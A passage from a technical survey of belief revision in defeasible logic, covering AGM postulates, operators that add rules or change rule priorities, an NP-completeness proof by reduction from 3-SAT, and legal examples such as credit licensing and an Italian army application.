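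New information doesn't automatically become a belief, contrary to AGM's success postulate. John's later report, for example, enters the theory without changing its conclusions. Conversely, adding only a priority can create a belief. If a theory contains p and ¬p with no ranking between them, it supports neither, but ranking p above ¬p makes p a belief.

Sometimes a person learns that a belief is unfounded without learning that it is false. Brewka handles this with *constraints*, formulas that are used to form consistent selections but never to support a conclusion. Suppose a theory implies that Tweety, a penguin, doesn't fly, and someone says not to believe this. We add the constraint "Tweety flies". Some selections now omit the fact that Tweety is a penguin, or the rule about penguins as it applies to Tweety, so the theory no longer implies that Tweety doesn't fly. It doesn't imply that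 Tweety flies either. A constraint therefore works much like a defeater, and more reliable formulas can override it.

The approach has drawbacks. The theory grows with every change, even when someone gives up a belief. Brewka leaves open how an agent should decide what to forget, and assumes that the agent already has the necessary information about reliability. Growth is less strange in law, where a repealing act is itself added to the statute book. But lawyers also want a list of the norms in force, and a theory that keeps every formula doesn't provide one.

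### Defining the operations by their results

Another approach is to name the operations by what happens to a conclusion. Di Florio and colleagues propose three definitions of this kind and leave their development to future work. For an initial theory D₀, a changed theory D and a conclusion φ:

- **Expansion:** D₀ does not prove φ, and D does.
- **Contraction:** D₀ proves φ, and D does not.
- **Revision:** D₀ proves φ, and D proves ∼φ.

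Here, a revision is named after the conclusion the theory loses, whereas AGM's "revision by p" is named after the conclusion that is added. The definitions specify only the result an operation must achieve. Unlike the AGM postulates, they do not limit what else it changes, so deleting every rule in the credit theory would count as a contraction by *creditActivity*.

In their work on preferences, Governatori and colleagues define expansion more narrowly, requiring that the opposite of φ was also unproved. For example, with no facts, the credit theory proves ¬*creditActivity* by s1. Adding *creditLicence* makes it prove *creditActivity* instead. This is an expansion by *creditActivity* under the first definition, since the permission was unproved and is now proved, but a revision under the narrower one, because the permission has replaced a proved prohibition.

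Di Florio and colleagues' definitions allow both descriptions, since φ can also be the prohibition. Such overlaps are common. Suppose a trader is licensed and insolvent, and the legislature deletes s4. The prohibition goes and the permission returns, because s2 still beats s1. This deletion is at once a contraction by the prohibition, an expansion by the permission and a revision. In classical logic, giving up one belief never brings in its opposite. The narrower definition of expansion seems better for comparison with AGM, where expansion displaces nothing, though a litigant who only wants to know how to obtain φ may find the broader one more useful.

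"Unproved" can mean two things. Olivieri and colleagues require contraction to end in −∂p, which means the logic can show that the new theory doesn't prove p. Di Florio and colleagues require only that no proof of p exists. If a theory has the rules ⇒ p and p ⇒ p, deleting the first leaves no proof of p, but the remaining loop prevents the logic from deriving −∂p. This deletion is a contraction for Di Florio and colleagues, while Olivieri and colleagues would require deleting both rules.

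### Changing facts, rules or priorities

A defeasible theory has three parts, and changing any of them can change a conclusion. Suppose again that the only fact is a credit licence, so the theory permits credit activity. The table shows ways to remove the permission. Those in the middle column leave neither permission nor prohibition provable, and those in the last column make a prohibition provable.

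| What changes | Contraction only | Revision to a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Impossible in this theory | Add *insolvent*, or remove *creditLicence* |
| Rules | Delete both s1 and s2, or add ⇒ ¬*creditActivity* without ranking it | Delete s2 |
| Priorities | Drop s2 > s1 | Replace s2 > s1 with s1 > s2 |

The facts cannot produce a bare contraction because s1, the general prohibition, applies to everybody. It takes effect whenever the permission fails, whether for lack of a licence or because of insolvency. Deleting s2 also brings the prohibition into effect, which may surprise a legislature that meant to withdraw the permission and leave the matter open.

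The kinds of change also differ in who makes them. A party to a case supplies evidence, a legislature enacts and repeals rules, and a lawyer may argue that one norm prevails over another. Governatori and colleagues concentrate on priorities because citizens usually can't change the norms or the facts.

Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, argue that changing the law should never involve changing the facts, which are evidence for applying norms in a case. Their example is a tax code with the rule *HighIncome* ⇒ *TopMarginalRate*, and a taxpayer, Nino, with a high income. Suppose we treat the conclusions as a belief set, delete *HighIncome*, and build a new theory that proves whatever remains. The new theory consists of the rule ⇒ *TopMarginalRate*, so withdrawing evidence about Nino has changed the tax code to make everyone pay the top rate, whatever they earn.

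Changing the rules can mean adding or deleting them. Olivieri and colleagues point out that both are easy if the damage doesn't matter. One can add a rule for the opposite conclusion, or delete every rule that supports the unwanted one. A more careful deletion has to account for how the rules work together.

A murder trial illustrates this. The prosecution has three rules for guilt, based on John's registered gun, a picture of John in the area, and a witness who heard John speak of the victim with hatred. The defence has three rules against guilt, on the grounds that the gun had not been fired for a long time, John works in the area, and many people hated the victim. The gun rule beats the first and third defence rules, and the picture and witness rules each beat the second. Deleting the gun rule is therefore enough to prevent a proof of guilt, but it doesn't prove innocence, because no defence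 rule beats the picture rule or the witness rule. Revision would require deleting all three prosecution rules.

If the ranking instead has each prosecution rule beat a different pair of defence rules, any two prosecution rules are enough for guilt. The defence then has to eliminate two of the three prosecution rules.

Olivieri and colleagues call a set of deletions *minimal* if no smaller part of it would suffice. They show that one can quickly check whether a given set is minimal, and state that finding one is NP-hard. The hardness claim looks wrong for the theories used in its proof, whose rules have no conditions. In such a theory, p becomes unprovable as soon as one rule against it is unbeaten. One can therefore find a minimal set by counting the rules that beat each opposing rule and deleting the smallest such group. In the trial with the second ranking, every defence rule loses to exactly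 two prosecution rules, and deleting either pair leaves a defence rule unbeaten, which blocks the proof.

### Operators that only add

Billington, Antoniou and colleagues (1999), in *Revising Nonmonotonic Theories*, defined operators for defeasible logic that follow AGM as far as its non-monotonic character allows. As Governatori and Rotolo restate them, the operators leave the facts alone and never delete a rule. For a single literal p, they work like this:

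Expansion by p leaves the theory unchanged if ∼p is defeasibly provable. Otherwise, it adds a rule n: ⇒ p and makes n superior to every rule for ∼p.

Contraction by p
  If p is not defeasibly provable, change nothing.
  Otherwise add a defeater  d: ⇝ ∼p
  and let no rule be superior to d.
```

In the earlier example, the legislator forgot to rank s4 above s2, so the theory proved neither the permission nor the prohibition for a licensed but insolvent trader. Expanding by *creditActivity* adds the rule n: ⇒ *creditActivity* and ranks it above s1 and s4. The new rule applies and defeats both opposing rules, so the theory now permits the trader to lend.

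The new rule has no conditions, so it also permits everybody else to lend, including traders who have no licence and act for nobody. Settling one case this way therefore abolishes the licensing system. Adding *creditLicence*, *insolvent* ⇒ *creditActivity* instead, with the same priorities, would confine the effect to insolvent traders with a credit licence. Governatori and Rotolo similarly recommend conditional exceptions. If A ⇒ B should not apply when C holds, they prefer to add C ⇒ ¬B, or the defeater C ⇝ ¬B, as a stronger rule and leave the original rule unchanged.

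The contraction example starts from the original theory with a licence as the only fact. Contracting by *creditActivity* adds the defeater d: ⇝ ¬*creditActivity*. Rule s2 still applies, but it cannot beat d, so the permission becomes unprovable. The prohibition does not return, because s1 still loses to s2 and a defeater cannot establish anything. The result is a bare contraction, which deleting s2 did not achieve. But it is as broad as the expansion, because d also blocks the permission of someone who acts for a licensed principal.

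Contraction can violate AGM's inclusion postulate, since contracting by *banned* restores a licensed, insolvent trader's permission to lend. Contraction also cannot remove facts. Contracting by *insolvent* adds a defeater against it, but *insolvent* stays in the extension because facts are strictly provable.

Billington and colleagues also define a revision operator. The expansion operator would work for revision without its first clause. Suppose the theory forbids a licensed, insolvent trader to lend, and we want it to permit lending instead. Expansion by *creditActivity* changes nothing, because the first clause leaves the theory unchanged when the prohibition is provable. Without that clause, expansion adds the same new rule and ranks it above s1 and s4, so the permission replaces the prohibition.

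Revising through the Levi identity takes an extra step to reach the same verdict. Contracting by the prohibition adds the defeater ⇝ *creditActivity*, which leaves neither verdict provable, and expansion can then add its rule. In classical logic, the contraction is necessary to avoid inconsistency. Here the priorities already prevent the contradiction, so the contraction's only lasting effect is a defeater that any later prohibition would also have to beat.

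### Contracting by two conclusions together

A legislature may accept each of two permissions separately but object to the combination. Suppose a licence allows its holder to lend and, under a separate rule, to take deposits:

```
l1: creditLicence ⇒ lend
l2: creditLicence ⇒ deposits
```

Contraction by both together is supposed to leave at least one of them unproved. The operator adds a defeater against each literal, with the other literal as its condition:

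```
d1: deposits ⇝ ¬lend
d2: lend ⇝ ¬deposits
```

For three literals, each defeater would have the other two as its conditions. Once all but one of the literals have been proved, a defeater is meant to block the last.

The outcome is odder when two literals are supported equally well. To prove *lend*, we must either beat d1 or show that its condition fails. No rule can beat d1, so we must derive −∂deposits. Rule l2 applies, so the only way to refute *deposits* is to make d2 applicable, and that requires +∂lend, which is what we set out to prove. Refuting *lend* is similarly circular, because it requires +∂deposits, which requires −∂lend. The logic therefore yields none of +∂lend, −∂lend, +∂deposits and −∂deposits.

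The legislature loses both permissions, although it objected only to the combination. Both count as contracted under Di Florio and colleagues' definition, but neither does under the stricter definition that requires −∂.

The circle breaks if one of the literals is indisputable. If *deposits* were a fact, d1 would apply and refute *lend*, d2 would then fail, and *deposits* would remain provable. A legislature can also break the circle by adding only one of the defeaters. With d1 alone, the theory proves *deposits* and refutes *lend*. This corresponds to selecting a single remainder in AGM, while adding both defeaters resembles a tie in which the selection function keeps neither.

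### Letting later norms prevail

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives an example of change by addition, in which an AI agent is meant to respect people's changing wishes about private information. A user named Karli first says "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she allows the agent to tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. When she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. The agent records each statement with its time, never edits or deletes any, and works out from the whole list what Karli currently permits.

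Each recorded norm has a context, a type of behaviour and an evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The agent uses norms only to check plans that it already has, so an obligation to share counts simply as a permission. For sensitive matters the agent treats everything as forbidden unless it can derive a permission. A stated permission that covers an act holds unless a prohibition defeats it, which can happen in two ways:

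1. The prohibition came later and covers everything that the permission covers.
2. The prohibition covers the act in question but does not cover everything that the permission covers. In this case the order is irrelevant.

Both norms must apply in the context at hand. Olson and colleagues prove four theorems about the results, which together cover the ways in which a permission and a prohibition can conflict:

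| Scope of the prohibition | What prevails |
|---|---|
| At least as broad as the permission, and stated earlier | The permission, as an exception |
| At least as broad as the permission, and stated later | The prohibition, completely |
| Narrower than the permission | The prohibition within its scope, in either order |
| Partly overlapping with the permission | The prohibition in the overlap, in either order |

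The later norm therefore prevails only when the prohibition is at least as broad as the permission. If Karli tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later forbids it to share her medical records, her children lose access. A lawyer who applied *lex specialis* would keep the earlier, more specific permission. But a specific prohibition survives a later general permission. This asymmetry suits privacy, where wrongly sharing a record usually does more harm than wrongly withholding it, but it would be strange for statutes in general.

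The formalism also has a setting for harmless activities, which treats them as permitted unless the agent can derive a prohibition. Both this setting and the cautious one allow only two verdicts, "permissible" and "impermissible". Under the cautious setting, "impermissible" means only that the agent cannot derive "permissible", so every contraction of a permission is also a revision to a prohibition. Rule s1 had the same effect in the credit theory.

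Olson and colleagues present the theorems as showing that the agent never judges the same act both permissible and impermissible in the same context. This follows almost immediately from defining one verdict as the failure to derive the other. The theorems are more informative about which norm prevails, although the proofs cover only one permission and one prohibition at a time.

The researchers also tested the rules in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that shares people's preferences with other users. It answered correctly in all 1,536 dialogues, which covered every type of conflict in the formalism. The researchers wrote both the dialogues and the correct answers. In one dialogue, Plato says not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then says that SocialBot may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is a refusal, because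 the two norms overlap and the prohibition takes precedence. But Plato might well have meant the second remark as an exception to the first. The test shows that SocialBot follows the rules, but it doesn't measure how often the rules match what people mean when they change their minds.

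## Changing only the priorities between rules

A legislature can add rules, but someone challenging an official decision usually has to accept the facts and the law as they stand. That person can still argue that the official gave priority to the wrong norm. *Superiority Based Revision of Defeasible Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2010) therefore keeps the facts and rules fixed and studies how the conclusions change when only the superiority relation changes. Governatori and colleagues extended the analysis in 2012. *Revision of defeasible preferences* (Olivieri, Cristani and Scannapieco, 2019) has as its main result that the problem is computationally difficult.

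Their motivating example is Charlie, an immigrant with an Italian parent, who lives in Italy and applies to join the army. As Governatori and colleagues tell it, Law 91 of 1992 supports the application and Article 51 of the Italian constitution counts against it:

```
law91: applicant ⇒ admit
art51: applicant ⇒ ¬admit
```

The army rejects Charlie under *lex superior*, which gives art51 > law91. Charlie's lawyer, Bob, appeals to *lex specialis*, arguing that Law 91 deals expressly with foreigners who want to join the army to obtain citizenship. He disputes neither the facts nor the meaning of the two norms.

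How much Bob has to show depends on who bears the burden. If the two principles cancel out, the theory has no priority between the rules and proves neither *admit* nor ¬*admit*. That helps Charlie if the army needs a legal ground to refuse him. If Charlie instead needs a legal ground to be admitted, Bob must establish the reverse priority, law91 > art51.

There is little point in defending a new ranking of the rules in court if the verdict would stay the same, so this analysis comes before any argument about which ranking is right. It does not settle that argument.

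### Three kinds of change in one case

Governatori and colleagues distinguish three *canonical cases*, which correspond to contraction, revision and expansion in their narrower sense:

1. The theory proves p, and we want it to refute p (from +∂p to −∂p).
2. The theory proves p, and we want it to prove the opposite (from +∂p to +∂∼p).
3. The theory proves neither p nor ∼p, and we want it to prove p (from −∂p to +∂p).

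In a criminal trial, a defence lawyer who only needs reasonable doubt about guilt is in the first position, and one who wants to prove innocence is in the second. A prosecutor is in the third if the rules do not yet prove guilt.

A dispute over fertility treatment contains all three. A couple who both have cystic fibrosis want assisted reproduction so that their child will be healthy. They can produce embryos, so they do not count as sterile. The facts are *embryo* and *anomaly*, and there are six rules:

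```
r0: ¬candidate          ⇒ ¬treatment
r1: ¬sterile            ⇒ ¬candidate
r2: embryo              ⇒ ¬sterile
r3: ¬sterile, anomaly   ⇒ candidate
r4: ¬sterile, anomaly   ⇒ ¬healthy
r5: anomaly, candidate  ⇒ healthy
```

Rules r0 and r1 represent Article 4 of Italian Act 40/2004, which allows the techniques only in cases of sterility. Rule r3 represents standard medical practice in 15 EU countries. An Italian judge prefers the statute to medical practice under *lex superior*, so r1 > r3. The theory proves ¬*sterile* by r2, then ¬*candidate* by r1, and ¬*treatment* by r0. It also proves ¬*healthy*, because r4 applies and r5 does not.

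The couple appeal to the European Court of Human Rights, which reverses the priority to r3 > r1. Now *candidate* is provable, r0 no longer applies, and the refusal of treatment no longer follows. But *healthy* is still unproved, because r5 now applies alongside r4, and without a priority between them they block each other. *Healthy* would be provable only with a further priority, r5 > r4.

| | r1 > r3 | r3 > r1 | r3 > r1 and r5 > r4 |
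|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate for the techniques? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of treatment | Proved | Unproved | Unproved |
| Healthy child? | No | Undecided | Yes |

The reversal is therefore a revision for *candidate*, but only a contraction for ¬*treatment* and ¬*healthy*. Adding r5 > r4 is an expansion by *healthy*. No ranking makes the couple's entitlement to treatment provable, since no rule has *treatment* as its conclusion. The couple have to rely on the principle that whatever the law does not forbid is permitted.

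The example also shows that a lot of legal argument takes place outside the formalism. Governatori and colleagues justify the reversal partly by *lex specialis*, which fits because r3 has the same condition as r1 and one more. They also invoke *lex superior* because r3 is a European directive, although they introduced the same rule as medical practice that was not a proper legal rule. The ranking changed because the source of r3 changed, and the triple (F, R, >) contains no information about sources. Rules r4 and r5 are medical generalisations, so doctors would have to settle the priority between them with evidence about children born after treatment.

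### Finding the step that fails

Changing a result requires knowing where the argument for the desired conclusion fails. Governatori and colleagues add four pairs of tags for this purpose. The tags describe how far a chain of rules gets and do not change the logic's conclusions.

| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +Σp | Some chain of rules leads to p, ignoring all conflicts. |
| +σp | Some chain leads to p, and none of its steps loses to a stronger applicable rule. Ties are allowed. |
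| +ωp | Some rule for p has all its conditions proved, so it can fail only at the last step. |
| +φp | Some chain leads to p, and no rule against any of its steps could apply under any ranking. |

Each tag has a negative counterpart, so −Σp means that demonstrably no chain leads to p.

In the credit example, the licensed but insolvent trader's permission to lend has +ω because s2 applies, and −σ because s4 also applies and beats s2. The argument for the permission fails only at its last step, so reversing s4 > s2 would be enough to restore it.

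Other arguments stall earlier. Suppose the credit theory also contains these two rules, with no priority between s5 and s6:

```
s6: settled ⇒ ¬banned
s7: banned  ⇒ ¬deposits
```

An insolvent trader who has settled with the creditors now falls under both s5 and s6, which block each other. This leaves the ban unproved, so s7, which has the ban as its condition, does not apply. The prohibition on taking deposits therefore has −ω, but it also has +σ because no step in its chain loses to a stronger rule. A regulator who wanted to enforce the prohibition would have to argue that s5 prevails over s6, since giving s7 a higher priority would not make it apply.

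Governatori and colleagues state that if p is provable, ∼p cannot have both +ω and +σ. This is mistaken, because the tags belong to conclusions and not to individual chains. The trader who has settled is a counterexample if he also has a licence. Lending is permitted, because s2 beats s1 and s4 does not apply, but the prohibition on lending has +ω through s1 and +σ through the chain from s5 to s4. The procedures omit this combination on the assumption that it is impossible. Tagging each chain separately would repair them.

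### Changing the result

Suppose we want to remove a provable conclusion p. The procedure depends on what happens to the chains for ∼p:

- If a rule for ∼p applies and loses at the last step, delete the priorities by which applicable rules for p beat it. Dropping art51 > law91 is a change of this kind.
- If a chain for ∼p stalls at an earlier tie, add priorities that carry it forward until it is at least level with the rules for p.
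- If every chain for ∼p loses somewhere along the way, the repair may involve adding, deleting and reversing priorities, and the tags give little guidance about where.
- If no chain leads to ∼p, attack a condition on which p depends. The refusal of treatment fell in this way, when r3 defeated ¬*candidate*.

A tie between conflicting rules can remove a conclusion, but it cannot prove the opposite one. Suppose ⇒ a and ⇒ ¬a block each other, and a ⇒ p is weaker than ⇒ ¬p. Making a ⇒ p the stronger rule does not prove p, because the theory still does not prove a. We must also give ⇒ a priority over ⇒ ¬a.

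More than one change of priorities may also work. If a ⇒ p and b ⇒ p are both available, and a and b are each blocked by a tie between rules, breaking either tie can be enough to prove p. A lawyer can then choose the priority that is easier to defend.

#### One winning rule or a team

When several rules support each side, there are two strategies for reversing the outcome. Governatori and colleagues compare them on a theory with four rules:

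```
r1: ⇒ p      r3: ⇒ ¬p      r1 > r3
r2: ⇒ p      r4: ⇒ ¬p      r2 > r4
```

The theory proves p, and we want it to prove ¬p. One strategy is to pick a single rule for ¬p, say r4, and make it beat every rule for p. We delete r2 > r4 and add r4 > r2 and r4 > r1. Rule r3 still loses to r1, but this no longer matters because r4 beats both r1 and r2.

The other strategy relies on team defeat in defeasible logic, where different rules for a conclusion can defeat different rules against it. We reverse both priorities, so that r3 > r1 and r4 > r2. This takes four edits (two deletions and two additions), compared with three for the strategy that uses a single winning rule.

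The team ranking is easier to repair later. If the legislature repeals r4, repairing the ranking with a single winner requires deleting r1 > r3 and adding r3 > r1 and r3 > r2, while repairing the team ranking requires adding only r3 > r2.

Governatori and colleagues make this point about a new rule that defeats r4, but the difference in that case is smaller than they suggest. Let the new rule be n: ⇒ p, with n > r4. A rule that loses to one opponent can still beat another, so r4 still defeats r2, and we only need to defeat n. For the team, adding r3 > n is enough. For the single winner, this would create the cycle r3 > n > r4 > r1 > r3, so we also have to delete r1 > r3.

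Which ranking changes least can depend on whether one counts the priorities that change or the conclusions that change. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, changing one priority affects five conclusions because it sets off a long chain of rules, while adding two priorities elsewhere achieves the same goal and affects fewer conclusions. They leave open which criterion to use. A court that wants to disturb the law as little as possible would presumably care more about the conclusions, since people act on those.

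### When no ranking is enough

Some conclusions are out of reach however one ranks the rules. Governatori and colleagues identify three obstacles:

- **No chain leads to the target.** Priorities only settle conflicts between rules, so they can't supply a missing argument. This is why no ranking proves *treatment*.
- **The target depends on a contradiction.** If the only rule for p is a, ¬a ⇒ p, proving p would require proving both a and ¬a. The dependence can also be indirect, as when the rules are a ⇒ b and ¬a, b ⇒ p.
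- **No rule opposes any step of the proof.** A conclusion with +φ stays provable under every ranking. In the original credit theory, nothing opposes s5, so an insolvent trader cannot escape the ban by arguing about priorities.

The last obstacle prevents both removing p and proving its opposite. But a conclusion can be irremovable even though every argument for it faces opposition. Suppose p has two independent supports, a and b. The argument against a assumes that the trader is resident, and the argument against b assumes that the trader is not:

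```
⇒ a     a ⇒ p     resident  ⇒ ¬a     ⇒ resident
⇒ b     b ⇒ p     ¬resident ⇒ ¬b     ⇒ ¬resident
```

Blocking a requires proving *resident*, and blocking b requires proving ¬*resident*. No ranking lets us prove both, so at least one of a and b always remains to support p, and p can still be proved.

Governatori and colleagues tried to list such patterns, but found that the patterns do not determine whether changing the priorities can remove a conclusion. They construct a theory with three supports for p in which clashes of this kind occur, but a suitable ranking still removes p. When they add two more supports for p, no ranking can remove it.

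### Why the general problem is hard

There is no simple test because deciding whether a change of priorities can remove a given conclusion is NP-complete. One can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The easy half of the proof is checking a proposed superiority relation. We verify that it has no cycles and compute the new extension, which takes linear time with Maher's algorithm.

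The other half translates a problem already known to be NP-complete into a question about priorities. In 3-SAT, the input is a formula made of clauses joined by "and", each of which joins three literals by "or". The task is to decide whether the formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. For a formula with clauses C₁, …, Cₙ, we build a theory with no facts and these rules:

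```
⇒ a           for each literal a in the formula
a ⇒ ci        for each literal a in clause Ci
⇒ ¬ci         for each clause Ci
¬ci ⇒ p       for each clause Ci
```

The literal ci stands for "clause i is satisfied", and p for "some clause fails". We start with a ranking in which each rule ⇒ ¬ci beats the rules for ci. Every ¬ci is then provable, and so is p. Since the rules contain no loops, the theory always proves or refutes each of its literals. It remains to show that some ranking removes p exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

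*If the formula is satisfiable, some ranking removes p.* Given an assignment that makes the formula true, we rank ⇒ a above the rule for its opposite, if there is one, for each true literal a, and leave all other rules unranked. The theory then proves every true literal in the formula. Each clause contains at least one of them, so some rule for ci applies. Neither that rule nor ⇒ ¬ci outranks the other, so ¬ci is unproved for every clause. None of the rules for p therefore applies, and we get −∂p.

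*If some ranking removes p, the formula is satisfiable.* Without p, every ¬ci must be unproved as well. The rule ⇒ ¬ci has no conditions, so only an applicable rule for ci can block it. Each clause therefore contains a literal that the theory proves. The theory never proves both a literal and its opposite, so we can make all the proved literals true, which satisfies the formula.

#### A worked formula

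The formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) is true only when x and y are both true. (Its clauses have two literals, but repeating one of them would make three.) The translation gives:

```
⇒ x        ⇒ ¬x        ⇒ y        ⇒ ¬y
x ⇒ c1     y ⇒ c1      ⇒ ¬c1      ¬c1 ⇒ p
x ⇒ c2     ¬y ⇒ c2     ⇒ ¬c2      ¬c2 ⇒ p
¬x ⇒ c3    y ⇒ c3      ⇒ ¬c3      ¬c3 ⇒ p
```

If ⇒ x ranks above ⇒ ¬x and ⇒ y ranks above ⇒ ¬y, with no other priorities, the theory proves x and y. Proving x lets the rules for c1 and c2 block ¬c1 and ¬c2, and proving y lets the rule for c3 block ¬c3. No rule for p then applies, so the theory no longer proves p.

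If we rank ⇒ ¬y above ⇒ y instead, the theory proves x and ¬y. Neither rule for c3 applies, so nothing opposes ⇒ ¬c3, and p is provable again.

If we add a fourth clause, (¬x ∨ ¬y), with its own four rules, no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Proving x and y leaves c4 without support, and every other choice leaves at least one of the other three clauses without support. Under every ranking, some ¬ci is unopposed, so the theory proves p.

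An irremovable p thus corresponds to an *unsatisfiable* formula. Governatori and colleagues prove this, but after the theorem they remark that a tautology produces a theory that cannot be revised. This is backwards, because a tautology is true under every assignment, so any ranking that settles all the conflicts between variables and their negations removes p, provided it leaves the rules for ci and ¬ci unranked. Their corollary, that some conclusions cannot be revised through priorities alone, still holds because unsatisfiable formulas exist.

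#### Proving a conclusion is just as hard

A small change to the construction shows that the other two canonical cases are also NP-complete. The change replaces all the rules for ¬ci and p with a single rule, c1, …, cn ⇒ p. Then p is provable under some ranking exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Adding the rule ⇒ ¬p, with priority over the rule for p, turns this into the question of whether a proved conclusion can be reversed.

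This conflicts with another result in the 2012 paper, which says that some ranking always proves p if a chain leads to it and it does not depend on a contradiction. The four clauses above are a counterexample. A chain leads to p, and p does not depend on a contradiction as Governatori and colleagues define it, because each ci has two supports and needs neither in particular. But proving all four ci would require proving a variable together with its negation. Their proof ranks every rule in the chain above the rules that oppose it, but here the chain contains rules that oppose each other.

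The hardness result is a problem for large bodies of regulation, where hundreds of conflicts may interact, but less so for an ordinary lawsuit. If the parties disagree about ten pairs of rules, each pair has three possible settings (one rule prevails, the other does, or neither does), so there are at most 59,049 rankings, and a computer can test all of them.

### Priorities that the law has already fixed

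The case for revising priorities depends on their being open to argument, and some are not because they are law. In the credit theory, the four priorities cover every pair of rules that can conflict. If the legislature enacted all four, an insolvent trader who argues for s2 > s4 is asking the court to disregard the statute, just like a trader who asks it to ignore s4.

Governatori and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. They suggest protecting from revision the pairs that the legislator has laid down or that follow from accepted principles. This is simple to formalise, because one only has to reject any new ranking that omits a protected pair. Protecting pairs doesn't make the search easier in the worst case, since the original problem is the special case with no protected pairs, and it makes more conclusions irremovable.

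The objection is strongest against the army example. Where a constitution binds the legislature, a statute does not normally override it just by being more specific. Otherwise the legislature could escape any constitutional limit by legislating in enough detail. Bob might do better to argue that Article 51, properly understood, does not cover Charlie's situation, but that argument concerns the rule's content, not its priority. Priority revision is more convincing where the accepted principles do not settle which rule prevails, for example when an older specific statute conflicts with a newer general one.

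Another difficulty is that the superiority relation is the same for everyone. Bob wants Law 91 to prevail in Charlie's case, but law91 > art51 makes it prevail for every applicant. One remedy is to let the theory derive its priorities. A rule such as a ⇒ (s > t) makes s stronger than t only when a holds. *Dynamic superiorities in Defeasible Logic* (Olivieri 2024) develops a logic that computes priorities case by case, arguing that the circumstances determine which rules may apply. In such a system, a party who wants a new priority has to find facts or rules that support it. This is closer to how lawyers argue, but it loses the appeal of the original problem, which was that priorities could be changed without changing the facts or the rules.

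The results about fixed rules remain useful in such a system. As Governatori and colleagues point out, if no ranking can remove a conclusion, how a theory derives its rankings doesn't matter. If some ranking can remove it, it helps to know every ranking that would. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) solves a similar problem for a formalism in which arguments rest on explicit assumptions. Its algorithm takes a conflict-free set of desired conclusions and lists every set of preferences over the assumptions that produces those conclusions. With such a list for a legal dispute, a lawyer could rule out the rankings that contradict enacted priorities and see whether any defensible one is left.

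## Which AGM postulates hold for defeasible theories

The AGM postulates are about belief sets, so to test them on a defeasible theory we must decide what counts as its beliefs. Governatori and colleagues use the literals that the theory defeasibly proves. In the table, K is the set of those literals.

The middle column covers the operators of Billington and colleagues, which add unconditional rules and defeaters. They adapted the postulates to defeasible logic and proved that their operators satisfy the adapted versions. The table applies the original AGM postulates to the definitions given earlier. For revision, it uses the expansion operator without its first clause. The last column covers changes of priorities. Several rankings often achieve the same goal, and "may fail" means that some of them violate the postulate.

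| Postulate | Adding rules | Changing priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction: closure, vacuity, extensionality | Hold | Hold |
| Contraction: inclusion | Fails | Fails |
| Contraction: success | Holds, except for strictly provable literals | Fails, unless irremovable literals count as logical truths |
| Contraction: recovery | Holds if K contained the literal | May fail |
| Contraction: conjunctive overlap | Fails | Fails if both literals must go |
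| Contraction: conjunctive inclusion | Holds if K contained both literals | Fails if both literals must go |
| Revision: closure, consistency, extensionality | Hold | Hold |
| Revision: success | Holds, unless the opposite is strictly provable | Fails |
| Revision: inclusion | Fails in a conflict | Does not arise |
| Revision: vacuity | Holds | Does not arise |
| Revision: superexpansion | Fails in a conflict | May fail |
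| Revision: subexpansion | Holds | May fail |
| Levi identity | Holds, unless the opposite is strictly provable | May fail |
| Harper identity | Fails | Fails |

Extensionality holds trivially because two literals are equivalent only if they are identical. The entries marked "fails in a conflict" matter little. Classical expansion by a contradictory belief produces every sentence, so no result can contain more, whereas the rule-adding expansion leaves the theory unchanged. "Does not arise" means that Governatori and colleagues define expansion and revision for different starting points, so the two cannot be compared.

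### Inclusion

Contraction should never add a belief, but in a defeasible theory it can:

```
r1: ⇒ a       r3: a ⇒ ¬p      r1 > r2
r2: ⇒ ¬a      r4: ⇒ p
```

This theory proves a, and r3 and r4 block each other, so it proves neither p nor ¬p. To give up a, we can add a defeater against it or drop r1 > r2. Either way, r3 no longer applies, so nothing opposes r4 and the theory proves p. Governatori and colleagues give this example without r2. Their version works only for the operators that add rules, because without r2 no change of priorities can remove a.

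Expansion can remove beliefs. Without the priority r1 > r2, the theory proves p. Adding that priority makes a provable, but p is no longer provable. The postulate that expansion keeps old beliefs therefore fails when taken alone. Governatori and colleagues list it as trivially satisfied, but they consider it only together with the postulate about expanding by something already believed.

Enforcing inclusion would have strange results in law. After lifting a ban on a licensed trader, for example, the legislature would have to re-grant the trader's permission to lend.

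### Success

The rule-adding contraction fails only for strictly provable literals, and AGM makes a similar exception for logical truths.

Priority revision has more exceptions, because some defeasible conclusions hold under every ranking. Governatori and colleagues try to describe these conclusions with proof tags, first +Δ and then +φ, but neither tag covers them all. Deciding whether a ranking can remove a literal is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no tag computable in polynomial time will mark exactly the conclusions that no ranking can remove.

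They also suggest treating each superiority relation as the counterpart of an interpretation in classical logic. A literal that no superiority relation refutes then counts as a logical truth, and the success postulate holds for all other literals. Recognising such logical truths is co-NP-complete, but so is recognising classical tautologies. The failure of the success postulate for contraction therefore seems less serious.

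The success postulate fails for revision. AGM requires it to hold without exception, but a chain of rules leading to p does not guarantee that revision can make p provable, as the 3-SAT construction showed. Governatori and colleagues count the postulate as satisfied because they define revision as a change that ends with p proved, and apply it only when such a chain exists.

### Recovery

With labels added, their counterexample to recovery looks like this:

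```
⇒ genuine      genuine ⇒ permitted      ⇒ ¬genuine
⇒ agent        agent ⇒ permitted        ⇒ ¬agent
```

The rule for *genuine* has priority over the rule against it, and the two rules about *agent* are unranked. The theory therefore proves that the trader's licence is genuine and that lending is permitted. Dropping that priority removes both conclusions. To get the permission back, we can restore the priority or rank ⇒ *agent* above ⇒ ¬*agent*. With the second option, the theory proves that the trader is somebody's agent but leaves open whether the licence is genuine.

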